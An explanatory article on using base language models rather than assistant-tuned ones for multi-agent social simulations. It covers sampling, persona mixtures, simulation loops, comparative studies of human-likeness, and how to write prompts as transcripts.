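# Running multi-agent social simulations on base language models

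## What a base model is and how an agent simulation uses one

A multi-agent social simulation is a computer model of a group of people in which a separate software agent represents each person and the agents respond to one another over time. In the 2020s, researchers began using large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to write what the agents say and do. Most chose models that developers had trained to act as helpful assistants. A base language model is the same kind of program before that training. It has learned to continue whatever text it is given, but it has not been trained to answer questions or follow instructions. Simulating a society with a base model takes different techniques and may produce different results.

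### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are mostly whole words and otherwise pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. A rare name or a misspelling breaks into more pieces, so a model can read and write the typos and slang of real forum posts.

Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Formally, as Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, writes it, a language model is a conditional distribution

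p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

over next tokens xᵢ, given the context x₁ … xᵢ₋₁. After the words "The study found that", in an illustration of Barolo's, a model might put 8% on "participants", 6% on "women", 5% on "men", 3% on "students" and shrinking amounts on thousands of others. The surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This goes on until the model produces a special end marker, the text reaches a length limit, or a string appears that the researcher has chosen as a stopping point.

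The researcher chooses how the software picks each token. It can always take the most probable one (greedy decoding), which gives the same text every time and tends to produce dull repetition. It can also sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, but the many improbable tokens together have enough probability that an absurd one is occasionally drawn. In the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture, greedy decoding completes "The city of Paris is" with "the capital of France", while pure sampling completes it with "accordion Tuesday gravel". A common compromise, nucleus or top-p sampling, draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up, say, 90% of the total probability.

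Temperature, written T, reshapes the probabilities before the draw. If s(w) is the raw score that the network computes for token w, then

P_T(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as training left them. In Barolo's example "participants" is 2.7 times as probable as "students"; at T = 0.5 the ratio rises to 7.1, and at T = 2 it falls to 1.6. Low temperatures therefore make text predictable, and high ones make it varied and eventually incoherent. Temperature 0 amounts to greedy decoding.

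Because the probability of any long text is tiny, researchers work with logarithms. The log-probability of an utterance u after a context c is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

log p(u | c) = Σ log p(uᵢ | c, u₁ … uᵢ₋₁)

A token with probability 0.08 adds −2.5 to a text's log-probability, and one with probability 0.03 adds −3.5. Computing this doesn't require generating any text. A researcher can take a reply that a real person wrote and measure the log-probability the model assigned to it at that point in the conversation, which tests how well the model fits human talk. Perplexity expresses the same measure as the exponential of minus the average log-probability per token. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among twelve equally likely tokens.

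The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once. Barolo gives 400,000 tokens for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and adds that text at the beginning and end of a long context tends to influence the output more than text in the middle. A model keeps nothing from one call to the next unless the software carries text over, so whatever an agent is supposed to remember, including who it is, must be in the window each time it speaks.

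### From base model to assistant

Pretraining produces the base model. Developers run a very large amount of text through the network, hide the next token at each position, and adjust the network's parameters to make the true next token slightly more probable. No one has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the token that comes next. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a typical recent mix of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, in sequences of 8,000 tokens. About 10 trillion of its tokens are synthetic (machine-written). Dolma, an older open corpus, has three trillion tokens, and Barolo reports that 85.3% of it comes from a general web crawl.

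A base model continues an instruction as it would any other text. If the prompt is a request for a letter of complaint, the model may continue with a second request, as in a list of writing exercises, or with a reply from another forum member who has had the same trouble. Barolo gave the same instruction to the base and assistant versions of one small model, Ministral-3-3B, and only the assistant version answered it.

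Post-training turns the base model into an assistant-tuned model, also called an "instruct" or "chat" model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token training on instructions paired with good answers and changes all of the model's parameters. The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank alternative replies to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and an optimisation procedure shifts the language model towards replies that this network scores highly. Many developers publish both the base and assistant-tuned versions. The Allen Institute's *Olmo 3* (2025) release also includes the intermediate stages and the training data, so researchers can compare the same model before and after each step.

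Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide stresses that an assistant-tuned model still only continues a sequence of tokens. The model looks like a conversation partner because the text follows a fixed layout, called a chat template. Control tokens mark where each turn begins and ends, and a label names the turn's role: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person, or "assistant" for the model. The template varies from model to model, even between two chat models that share a base. According to Alibaba's documentation for its Qwen model family, the "Instruct" models follow the predefined template and the "Base" models do not.

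Some base models are less clearly separate from chat models. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) states that the pretraining data for the Japanese model PLaMo 2.0 included question-and-answer data encoded with the same separator token as its later chat template, and that the model had certain chat abilities before post-training began. "Base" refers to a stage of training, so a base model may already have seen assistant-style text.

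### A mixture of speakers

Many different people write the text on the web, and most documents don't explicitly describe their authors. Andreas argues that a model trained to predict this text still has to infer something about the author, because what comes next depends on who is writing. He tested the idea on a toy encyclopedia with three types of author. Some believe the propositions in set A, some believe those in set B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, even where the two contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles, each with ten propositions by a single unnamed author, and trained a small neural language model on them.

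The model's output as a whole contradicted itself, as the encyclopedia did, but most individual articles were consistent. Of the articles, 31% fit an A author, 33% fit a B author, and 36% fit only an author who believed everything. A simple classifier given the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author's camp with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A articles, the model produced A propositions 89% of the time.

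Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, express the same view as a formula for dialogue:

p(u|c) = ∫ p(u|c,z) p(z|c) dz

Here u is the next utterance, c is the context so far, and z is the unseen speaker, including their moods, beliefs and aims. p(z|c) is the probability, given the context, that z is the speaker, and p(u|c,z) is the probability that z would now say u. The integral sums the product of these two probabilities over all possible speakers.

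Suppose a forum post breaks off after "Boiler's gone again, third time since October, and the". A tenant would probably go on to mention the landlord who ignores the calls, a homeowner might mention the warranty, and a landlord might mention the tenant who wants money off the rent. With invented numbers, suppose that, given the half-post, the writer is 50% likely to be a tenant, 30% a homeowner and 20% a landlord, and that the next word is "landlord" with probability 0.4 if a tenant is writing and 0.01 otherwise. The integral is then a sum of three terms, 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.205, which is the overall probability that the next word is "landlord". If the model samples "landlord", the probability that the writer is a tenant rises to 0.2/0.205, about 98%, and the rest of the post will very likely read as a tenant's complaint. Another run from the same half-post may sample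 "tenant" instead, and the rest will then probably read as a landlord's complaint.

Kang and colleagues describe this as first drawing a speaker and then an utterance. Sampling from the model produces the same distribution, but no speaker is chosen at the start. Andreas points out that the model begins with no commitment to any set of beliefs, and that information about the speaker enters the text gradually during sampling. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares this to a game of twenty questions in which the answerer never settles on an object and only keeps each answer consistent with the earlier ones. A few traits in a prompt fit many possible people, so two runs of a simulation can give the same agent incompatible histories. A researcher who wants one stable person must add context to narrow the possibilities (persona binding).

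Kang and colleagues derive the formula for real human conversation, then argue that a base model approximates it because pretraining minimises the divergence between the model's distribution and that of the corpus. The argument holds in an idealised limit, with unlimited data, converged training and a corpus that represents people fairly. Ten trillion synthetic tokens make the last condition doubtful, since some of the speakers in a modern mixture are machines, and a few of them may well be AI assistants. A model's samples can also contradict themselves. Andreas quotes one from an instruction-trained GPT-3 model, whose narrator never ate grilled cheese before her mother died and then recalls her mother always making it for her as a child. The mixture view is best taken as a good description of what pretraining pushes a model towards.

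In post-training, by contrast, developers try to make the model respond to the same request in much the same way every time and in one recognisable voice. This default character is the assistant persona. Kang and colleagues claim that the personality part of z then becomes largely independent of c, meaning that the context still determines what the speaker is trying to do but has little effect on who the speaker is. An assistant-tuned model that receives the boiler post as a user's message will normally reply with sympathy and a list of things to check, whereas a base model would finish the post. The independence is only partial, because assistant-tuned models do play characters on request, and a research field relies on this. Researchers disagree about how much of the default voice remains when they do, and there is evidence that base models resemble people more closely.

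### The loop of a simulated society

*From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, divides a simulated person into a profile, a memory, a planning module and an action module. In a running society these parts work in a cycle, which is easiest to follow in an example. In *Towards Objectively Benchmarking Social Intelligence for Language Agents at Action Level*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2024) used a small virtual town that other researchers had built a year earlier, and gave one inhabitant at a time a social task. Isabella Rodriguez, for instance, has to get people to come to her Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe.

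1. Persona. The program writes into the prompt who the agent is. Isabella's entry has fields for name, age, innate and learned traits, lifestyle, living area and current concerns, and the party goes under the last of these.
2. Memory. From a store of past events and summaries of earlier conversations, the program fetches what seems relevant now.
3. Observation. The program adds where the agent is, what is going on there and what the people present have said so far.
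4. Speech or action. The language model generates the agent's next utterance, plan or deed.
5. Update. Ordinary code turns the output into a change in the shared world: it adds a line to the conversation, moves a character, stores a new memory. The next agent starts from the altered state.

Common designs assume a model that follows instructions at several of these points. The persona is often an instruction to behave like a certain person, say a 35-year-old conservative from Texas. Fetching memories by keyword or numerical similarity doesn't require the model to follow instructions, but "reflection", in which the model condenses old memories into general conclusions, usually does. Observation only requires the program to write text. Step 4 relies most on following instructions. In the standard conversation prompt of Wang and colleagues, the model must give the speaker's next line and decide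 whether the conversation is over, with both answers in JSON, a format of labelled fields that software can read. Their planning prompts require three to five sentences, one per line, with nothing before or after. Step 5 depends on the model meeting these requirements, since the code can change the world only if it can parse what the model wrote.

Even assistant-tuned models once struggled to keep to output formats such as JSON. Wang and colleagues found two open chat models from 2023, Llama-2-13b-chat and Baichuan-2-13b-chat, unstable under the original instructions. For both, they simplified the conversation prompt, dropped the JSON, treated the output as the plain text of the utterance and ended each conversation at a limit of eight rounds. They ran the full simulation only with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Post-trained models now follow such formats reliably, but the workaround is still useful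 for base models. It moved the decision to end a conversation from the model to the program, and a base model needs the program to make more such decisions.

The loop also goes beyond the mixture formula, which describes only the next utterance. Each sampled utterance joins the context for later ones, so a stray line from one agent becomes part of what every other agent responds to. A model that writes lifelike single replies could still produce an unlifelike society after a thousand turns. Anyone building on a base model needs to know how to make it work in this loop, even though it has no training in obeying the loop's instructions, and how doing so changes both the single replies and the society they produce.

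## Deciding between a base model and an assistant-tuned one

Running a base model in a simulation loop takes more work than running an assistant-tuned one. The extra work is worthwhile only if base models resemble people more closely in the respects that matter for the question under study. Several research groups have tested this by comparing base models with the assistant-tuned versions their developers made from them. The two models in each pair share an architecture and pretraining, so any difference in how well they fit a record of human behaviour must come from post-training or from how the researchers prompted them.

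### Predicting what people choose

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, with the instructions, stimuli and answers in order. In one experiment, participants saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key for a real English word and another for an invented one. The researchers ran each model over the transcripts and recorded the probability it assigned to each human response. They measured fit by the negative log-likelihood, which is the log-probability of the human response with its sign reversed, averaged over responses, so a lower value means a closer fit.

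They compared models from three families, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3, and the base model fitted better in almost every pair. To express the size of the gap they used Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores:

d = (M_post − M_base) / SD

Here M_post and M_base are the average negative log-likelihoods of the post-trained and base models in one experiment. Binz and colleagues averaged d over all experiments. Post-training consistently worsened the fit, but only slightly for any one prediction. The average d was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, and 0.07 for models extended to handle images. All three are below 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.11 means that a random score from the post-trained model is worse than a random score from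 the base model about 53% of the time.

However, the advantage of base models over their instruction-tuned versions has grown with each generation of Alibaba's Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations, even though developers now put a lot of machine-written text into pretraining. A 2024 finding that the two kinds of model were interchangeable may no longer hold.

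Post-trained models tend to put most of their probability on one answer, and negative log-likelihood penalises confident mistakes heavily. Overconfidence alone wouldn't change which answer is most probable, so it wouldn't reduce how often that answer matches the human one. But Binz and colleagues found that the post-trained models were also less accurate on the experiments with discrete choices.

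Repeated games come closer to a society because players respond to what others have done to them. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and assistant-tuned models on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and repeated matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each of the persuasion game's 20 rounds, a seller learns whether a product is good, sends the buyer a message and profits from any sale. Buyers who have been misled become wary. For each decision, the researchers gave the model the history so far and correlated its probabilities for the permitted answers with what the person chose.

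The base model had the higher correlation in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. It won about five times as often as it lost whether both models received the same plain-text prompt or both received the chat template, so the format doesn't explain the result. Telling the models to predict what a human would do or to act selfishly didn't help. These counts show only which model came closer, not how much closer it came.

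The result reversed when there was no history. The assistant-tuned model won 4.1 times as often as the base model on matrix games played only once, and 2.2 times as often on choices between two lotteries. It also did better in the first round of the repeated games. Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that post-training shifts a model from describing behaviour towards prescribing it, because it rewards answers that people approve of. In simple one-off choices, people often act much as theory recommends, but after several rounds they retaliate, return favours and hold grudges. Agents in a running simulation almost always have a history with one another, so the result favours base models for that use. One reservation is that the human participants were all playing against language models, although most did not know it.

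Binz and colleagues found that post-training made models worse at predicting human responses in every domain, including risky choice. This seems to conflict with the lottery result, but the two tests measure different things. The lottery test correlates a model's probability with the share of people who chose each gamble, so a model can do well on it while being far too confident. Psych-201 measures the probability the model assigns to each individual response.

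### Predicting what people write

Agents in a simulated society mostly talk, so their prose matters as much as their choices. Kang and colleagues took conversations from five collections, cut each one off before a human turn, and had each model write that turn eight times. One collection is from Reddit, two are of people chatting with AI assistants, and two are of pairs of people planning a trip or booking restaurants and hotels together. Kang and colleagues name seven pairs of models and give full results for six.

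Their first measure is perplexity, the model's average uncertainty per token, which they computed for each model on the real person's reply and on the model's own samples. If a model has learned how people write, the two values should be similar. If perplexity is low on the model's own text but high on human text, the model writes in a narrow style that people don't share.

Two other measures compare sets of replies. MAUVE uses a separate model to turn each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, groups the human and model replies into clusters, and scores how similarly the two sets are distributed across those clusters. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 means the method can hardly tell the sets apart. A model loses points both for leaving out things that people write and for writing things that they rarely write. Self-BLEU measures repetition among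 the eight replies to the same conversation by counting the runs of words each reply shares with the other seven, so a low score means varied replies.

The Reddit results show the effect of tuning most clearly. In each cell the base model's value comes first and the tuned model's second.

| Model | Perplexity on human replies | Perplexity on its own replies | MAUVE | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
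| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.2 → 23.2 | 19.3 → 6.9 | 0.97 → 0.69 | 0.012 → 0.055 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10.7 → 13.4 | 17.2 → 10.4 | 0.97 → 0.90 | 0.015 → 0.079 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7 → 36.8 | 17.9 → 2.9 | 0.96 → 0.41 | 0.011 → 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.9 → 32.2 | 16.5 → 2.8 | 0.97 → 0.77 | 0.011 → 0.202 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5 → 129.9 | 23.3 → 3.8 | 0.96 → 0.75 | 0.009 → 0.295 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.3 → 86.0 | 21.2 → 3.3 | 0.96 → 0.78 | 0.012 → 0.314 |

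*Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang et al., 2026) reports that tuning typically raises perplexity on human Reddit text by 50% to 100%. Its table shows a wider range, from a 25% rise for Mistral-Small to a ninefold rise for Qwen3-8B, so the choice of tuned model matters a great deal.

On Reddit, the base models' perplexity is 22% to 61% higher on their own samples than on human replies, and on one of the AI-chat collections it is up to 2.5 times as high. Kang and colleagues describe the two perplexities as nearly equal, which understates the gap. The tuned models have a larger gap in the opposite direction. Tuned Qwen3-14B has a perplexity of 3.3 on its own replies and 86 on human ones.

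The base models' high MAUVE scores of 0.95 to 0.97 hold for Reddit and mostly for the two AI-chat collections, though Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.86 and 0.82 on those. On the two task collections, the base models scored only 0.46 to 0.71. They still beat their tuned versions on the travel-planning conversations, but on the booking conversations the tuned versions of both sizes of Qwen2.5 scored slightly higher. Tuned Mistral-Small also beat its base version on one measure of diversity. Its Self-BLEU was lower on one AI-chat collection, meaning that its replies shared fewer phrases, although they were still less varied in meaning.

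In one of the travel conversations, a participant had a private list of ten preferences, including outdoor seating because of COVID, and the partner opened by asking how they were. The human in this role said they were fine and thanked the partner, and the base model wrote almost the same. The tuned model wrote that it was fine, was in town for the day, and would like COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. On average, the tuned models' turns contained 2.8 to 6.6 identifiable preferences, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people. Part of this gap arose because tuned models copied phrases from the list, which made their preferences easier to detect. Still, agents that recite their profiles when greeted would make a simulated society less realistic.

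Kang and colleagues also labelled each turn in the booking conversations by its function, such as informing, requesting or thanking, and measured how far sequences of these acts were from the human ones. Over sequences of three turns, the base models came closer in four of the six pairs, while the tuned models came closer for Qwen2.5 at both sizes. The 14B versions were nearly equal over three turns (0.325 for base, 0.321 for tuned, where lower is better), but the tuned version was clearly closer on single acts, at 0.119 against 0.175. Booking a table is the kind of helpful exchange that post-training covers well, which may be why the tuned models did about as well as the base models here.

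### The case for assistant-tuned models

The best evidence for assistant-tuned models comes from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*. They combined 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions, from moral dilemmas to political surveys, and tested how well 45 models could predict the share of a group that gives each answer. Their score is

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

where P is the real distribution of answers, Q the model's prediction and U an even spread over the options. TVD, total variation distance, is the amount of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A perfect prediction scores 100 and a guess that spreads probability evenly scores 0. To avoid dividing by zero, Hu and colleagues use each dataset's average distance in the denominator.

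Among models with more than 10 billion parameters, the tuned versions usually scored higher than the base versions, often by a wide margin. Tuning raised Qwen2.5-72B from 13.3 to 27.6 and Llama-3.1-70B from 1.2 to 16.6. Among smaller models, the base versions tended to score higher. OLMo-2-7B fell from 2.6 to −21.4 after tuning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial assistant from early 2025, had the highest score, 40.8. The best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9.

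Within these averages, the effect of tuning depended strongly on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when answers spread evenly over the options. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people largely agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss beyond that. On a question with two options, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24, so the base model becomes the better predictor once the minority exceeds roughly a quarter. Hu and colleagues estimate that narrower predictions lower tuned models' scores by 1.7 points on average, while the other effects of tuning, probably including better instruction-following, raise them by 6.5.

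How Hu and colleagues obtained the predictions limits what their results mean for a simulated society. They read a base model's prediction from the probabilities of the answer letters, but asked a tuned model to state what percentage of the group would choose each option, so the tuned models were forecasting a group's answers. When the researchers read tuned models' answer probabilities directly, as if each model were a respondent, the scores dropped sharply and in many cases went far below zero. An agent in a simulated society is in the respondent's position. A designer can still ask the tuned model for percentages and have the program draw each agent's choice from them. This works for a vote or a purchase, but it doesn't give the agent anything to say.

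The matched pairs also leave out a choice that research teams often face, between a very large commercial assistant and a much smaller open base model. In SIMBENCH, scores rose with model size, and across eight models they correlated at 0.94 with performance on a test of knowledge and reasoning. A large assistant's greater knowledge of people may outweigh the damage from its tuning, at least on questions where a population mostly agrees. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower when it reasoned before answering, which agrees with the loss that Binz and colleagues found in reasoning models.

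Tuned models are also far easier to operate, since they follow the rules of a game, call tools and handle the memory and formatting steps of the loop. Base models depend more on the layout of the prompt. When Shapira and colleagues removed the structured format from their prompts, the base models put so little probability on the permitted answers that the researchers couldn't evaluate them. Kang and colleagues report that base models sometimes leave the conversation and may lose track of a speaker's intentions over a long context. Base models can also write abusive text, which may be realistic in a study of online moderation but is a problem if real people take part in the simulation.

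An assistant-tuned model's politeness can distort a study. Even the best models in SIMBENCH, all of them assistant-tuned, often did worse than a uniform guess on questions about manipulative attitudes and belief in conspiracies. Moon and colleagues describe how post-training weakens the negative traits in the characters a model plays. They call this a "Lake Wobegon effect", after the fictional town where all the children are above average. This is a problem for simulations of rumour or harassment, which need characters with those traits.

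### Models trained on human behaviour

Post-training doesn't have to produce an assistant. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a Llama model trained further on transcripts of psychology experiments. On experiments absent from its training data, Centaur fitted human responses better, with an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). That improvement is about two and a half times as large as the loss from instruction tuning.

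Results on SIMBENCH are more mixed. Centaur raised the score of Llama-3.1-70B from 1.2 to 8.5, about half the gain from ordinary instruction tuning. Unlike instruction tuning, it kept the base model's ability to predict divided opinions. A smaller version, Minitaur-8B, scored 14.5, compared with 4.1 for the base model of the same size and −0.2 for the assistant-tuned one. Centaur learned from people's answers in experiments, so it is a candidate for agents who decide, bid or vote, but neither group tested how it talks.

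For conversation, the counterpart is a user language model, which is trained on the human side of conversations with AI assistants. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, which Kang and colleagues cite, Naous and colleagues train such models and argue that better assistants make worse simulators of users. They did not explore plain base models as simulators, so their work does not show how much the extra training adds over a base model. The training goal also matters. In another study that Kang and colleagues cite, a simulator that learned to score well with an automated judge assigned a lower probability to what people had really written.

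### Which base models are available

You can only use a base model if its developer publishes it. The comparisons above used models of these sizes, in billions of parameters (B).

| Family | Developer | Base sizes tested | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | 0.5B to 72B | Hu and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 8B, 14B | Kang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | 8B, 70B | Hu and colleagues |
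| Gemma 3 | Google | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Hu and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 | Allen Institute | 7B, 13B, 32B | Hu and colleagues |
| Mistral Small | Mistral AI | 24B | Kang and colleagues, Moon and colleagues |

The Allen Institute continued to release base models with Olmo 3, and Alibaba evidently released at least some for Qwen3.5, since Binz and colleagues measured the gap between base and assistant-tuned versions there. Large base models are scarcer. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B, released in 2024, fit human responses in Psych-201 most closely, but Binz and colleagues note that Alibaba has not released base models in the larger sizes for its latest generations. A researcher may therefore have to choose between a newer, smaller base model and an older, larger one that lacks information about recent events. Anthropic and OpenAI offer the closed models in SIMBENCH only in assistant-tuned form.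 Developers decide whether to publish a base model release by release, so it is worth checking for a download labelled "Base" or "PT" (pretrained) before designing a simulation around a model family.

### Choosing by the purpose of the simulation

All of these tests score single replies or choices. The model receives a real context, such as a game history or a Reddit thread, and researchers compare its next move with the human one. Its answer never becomes part of its later context, as it would in a free-running simulation, so these tests can't show whether small differences between models cancel out or build up over hundreds of turns.

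Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, explain why it is uncertain how individual behaviour carries over to a society. Some collective patterns appear even when individuals are crude and alike, as in Thomas Schelling's model of housing, where simple identical preferences are enough to produce segregated neighbourhoods. Other patterns depend on people being different. If everyone imitates others by the same rule, the population drifts predictably to consensus, and a simulation adds little to the mathematics. They reviewed 21 simulations built on language models and found that fewer than half explicitly checked how much the agents varied. Most of those that did found less variation than in real populations. They recommend that researchers report variation alongside averages and limit their claims to broad collective patterns when variation is too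 low.

The choice therefore depends mainly on whether the result needs agents who differ and who talk like people, or agents who reliably do what the program requires:

- For a simulation of open conversation, such as a forum, the spread of a rumour or a quarrel between political camps, use a base model, preferably one with more than 10 billion parameters. The evidence on wording, diversity and divided opinion all points this way.
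- For a simulation in which agents must follow detailed rules, use tools or manage long plans, use an assistant-tuned model and check its variation against human data. The same applies when the question concerns what most people would do and most people agree.
- For repeated bargaining, trust or retaliation, let a base model choose between a few fixed answers in a structured prompt, and consider a model such as Centaur if the decisions resemble laboratory tasks.
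- For a project that needs both natural speech and reliable bookkeeping, let a base model write the dialogue and give memory, planning and tool use to an assistant-tuned model, which can also pick the best of several base-model replies without rewriting them.

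## Writing the prompt as a transcript

A researcher can give an assistant-tuned model the order "You are Maria. Reply politely to Peter." and get Maria's reply. A base model continues the two sentences like any other text, which may not produce a reply from Maria. The sentences could come from a set of role-play cards for a language class, where a likely next line is "You are Peter. You are angry about the road." They could also open the rules of a game, or a character sheet that goes on to list Maria's age and hobbies.

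A small informal test on the base version of Llama-3-8B illustrates how a base model extends an instruction when it has nothing else to continue. The experimenter repeatedly fed the model's output back in as its next input beneath a fixed opening text, with about 20 runs for each of several openings. Empty prompts and single tokens produced no structured text. With "You are a helpful assistant." at the top, the model produced talk about roles by repeating the sentence, and in later rounds the text turned into declarations such as "I will fire my entire staff." The experimenter concluded that a base model needs at least minimal priming to produce structured, role-based language. The evidence for this is weak, because one person ran the test on one compressed model, and stray text from the command-line program contaminated some of the control runs. A simple pattern search scored the output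 and counted any "I will" as a sign of initiative, so the line about the staff would have counted. Feeding a model its own output also encourages repetition.

Base models sometimes follow instructions, but not reliably. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained pretrained models on responses alone, with the instructions removed, and the models then followed instructions. The researchers infer that pretraining already leaves a mapping from instructions to responses, which a little further training brings out. However, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) notes that base models struggle to follow instructions given directly in a prompt. A simulation that calls the model thousands of times can't depend on such an unreliable ability, but it can depend on the model to continue a text.

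### The parts of a transcript

A transcript prompt is a record of a conversation that breaks off where the agent is about to speak. The heading or setting line establishes the kind of document and the occasion. Speaker labels show who is talking and how the document marks a change of speaker. The earlier turns provide most of the information, because they show how long people talk, how well they spell, how they treat one another and what they already know. The prompt ends with the agent's label and a colon, so that the most probable continuation is that person's words. It should not end with a space, because in many models' vocabularies the space is part of the next word's token.

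Kang and colleagues wrote their base-model prompts as transcripts, with no system message or instructions. They gave the tuned models the same conversations with instructions around them.

| Conversation | Prompt for the base model | Instructions to the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit thread | Thread title, original post, comments under bracketed usernames, then the target user's name and a colon | Simulate this Reddit user, continue naturally, write only the comment |
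| Chat with an AI assistant | Turns labelled "User" and "Assistant", then an open "User" label | Continue naturally as the user, write only the next utterance |
| Travel planning | A list headed "User goals", the line "Conversation so far", labelled turns, then an open "User" label | Simulate the user in a conversation about an itinerary, write only the utterance |
| Restaurant and hotel booking | The user's goal, a row of dashes, turns labelled "USER" and "SYSTEM", then an open "USER" label | Continue the dialogue as the user, write only the next utterance |

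In three of the four tuned-model prompts, the instruction to write nothing else appears twice. The base model doesn't need this instruction because the software cuts its text at the next speaker's label.

The two templates that begin with goals show how a transcript can convey an agent's aims. In one travel conversation, the list of goals included a rented car and a preference for places with parking. After the assistant recommended a venue, the base version of Mistral-Small-24B asked whether there was a place to park, though nothing in the prompt had told it to pursue the goals. Some lines come out worse. In a chat where the real user asked an AI assistant which version it was, the same model wrote "How can we make you the me?" The Reddit prompts covered only exchanges between two people, so the results don't show how well the layout works with three or more.

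### A village council, rewritten

Chat-style prompts for simulated people can be long. The one in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) has a persona block with headings for values, verbal quirks, expression style, usual length and background. It then tells the model to match the person's tone and not to answer as an assistant, analyst or narrator. The invented example below is shorter. Three members of a village council are discussing a road closure, and the next speaker is Maria, who chairs the meeting. The third column, read from top to bottom, is the complete transcript prompt. A slash marks a line break.

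| Part | Chat-style prompt | Transcript prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | You are at a meeting of Ashcombe village council about closing Mill Lane to cars. Peter Hallam, a farmer, and Aisha Khan, who runs the shop, are also there. | Ashcombe Village Council, 14 March. Item 4, closing Mill Lane to cars. Present: Maria Dunn (chair), Peter Hallam (Mill Farm), Aisha Khan (the shop). Typed up from the recording by Maria. |
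| Private knowledge | Secret: the county has refused to pay for the barriers. Do not reveal this unless someone asks. | The county's letter had come that morning, no money for barriers. I hadn't told the other two. |
| Manner and history | You are Maria, 61, patient and polite. Reply in one or two sentences. (The program adds what the others have said as user messages.) | AISHA: It's half eight till nine, that's all I'm asking. / MARIA: Thank you, Aisha. Peter, you've had your hand up. / PETER: My combine's eleven foot wide. Where's it meant to go, over the church? / AISHA: You don't combine in March, Peter. |
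| Cue | Write Maria's next message. Do not narrate, and never mention that you are an AI. | MARIA: |

The heading replaces "You are at a meeting". Meeting records don't address anyone as "you", so the prompt doesn't use the second person. The item number implies that items one to three are over, so the speakers are less likely to introduce themselves.

If Maria is the typist, her private knowledge fits naturally into the transcript, because people put such remarks in their own notes. The instruction not to reveal the secret has no exact equivalent. "I hadn't told the other two" establishes that she has kept the secret so far, but notes like these often lead up to the writer telling the others, and the model may write that. If the study depends on how well secrets are kept, the researcher should sample the turn many times and count how often Maria reveals hers.

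Maria's one earlier line now shows that she is patient and polite, and how briefly she talks. Peter's sarcasm and Aisha's answer show that people at this table can be rude, which a rule about politeness would have discouraged. The prompt no longer gives Maria's age. If it matters, you can include it in a remark or in a backstory, the long first-person life narrative that researchers sometimes place before the dialogue.

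A chat template normally has one role for the user and one for the assistant, so Peter and Aisha would share one role and Maria would have the other. The transcript gives all three speakers the same standing. It also omits the ban on mentioning AI, because a record of a village meeting is unlikely to mention AI anyway, and the ban would make the document look like one about AI. Describing the characters as AI systems would change the frame even more.

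### Choosing the genre

The same scene could be written as a forum thread, an interview, meeting minutes, a play or a chat log. Kang and colleagues used a single layout for each kind of conversation, so their results don't show how much the layout matters. Without a comparison of layouts for the same scene, the choice has to rest on what each kind of document usually contains.

A forum thread suits arguments among strangers. It brings blunt opinions, slang, typos and replies to much earlier comments, along with links, edits, moderators' notices and people who stop replying. The participants share no physical setting, so they can't see each other shake their heads, and anyone can join.

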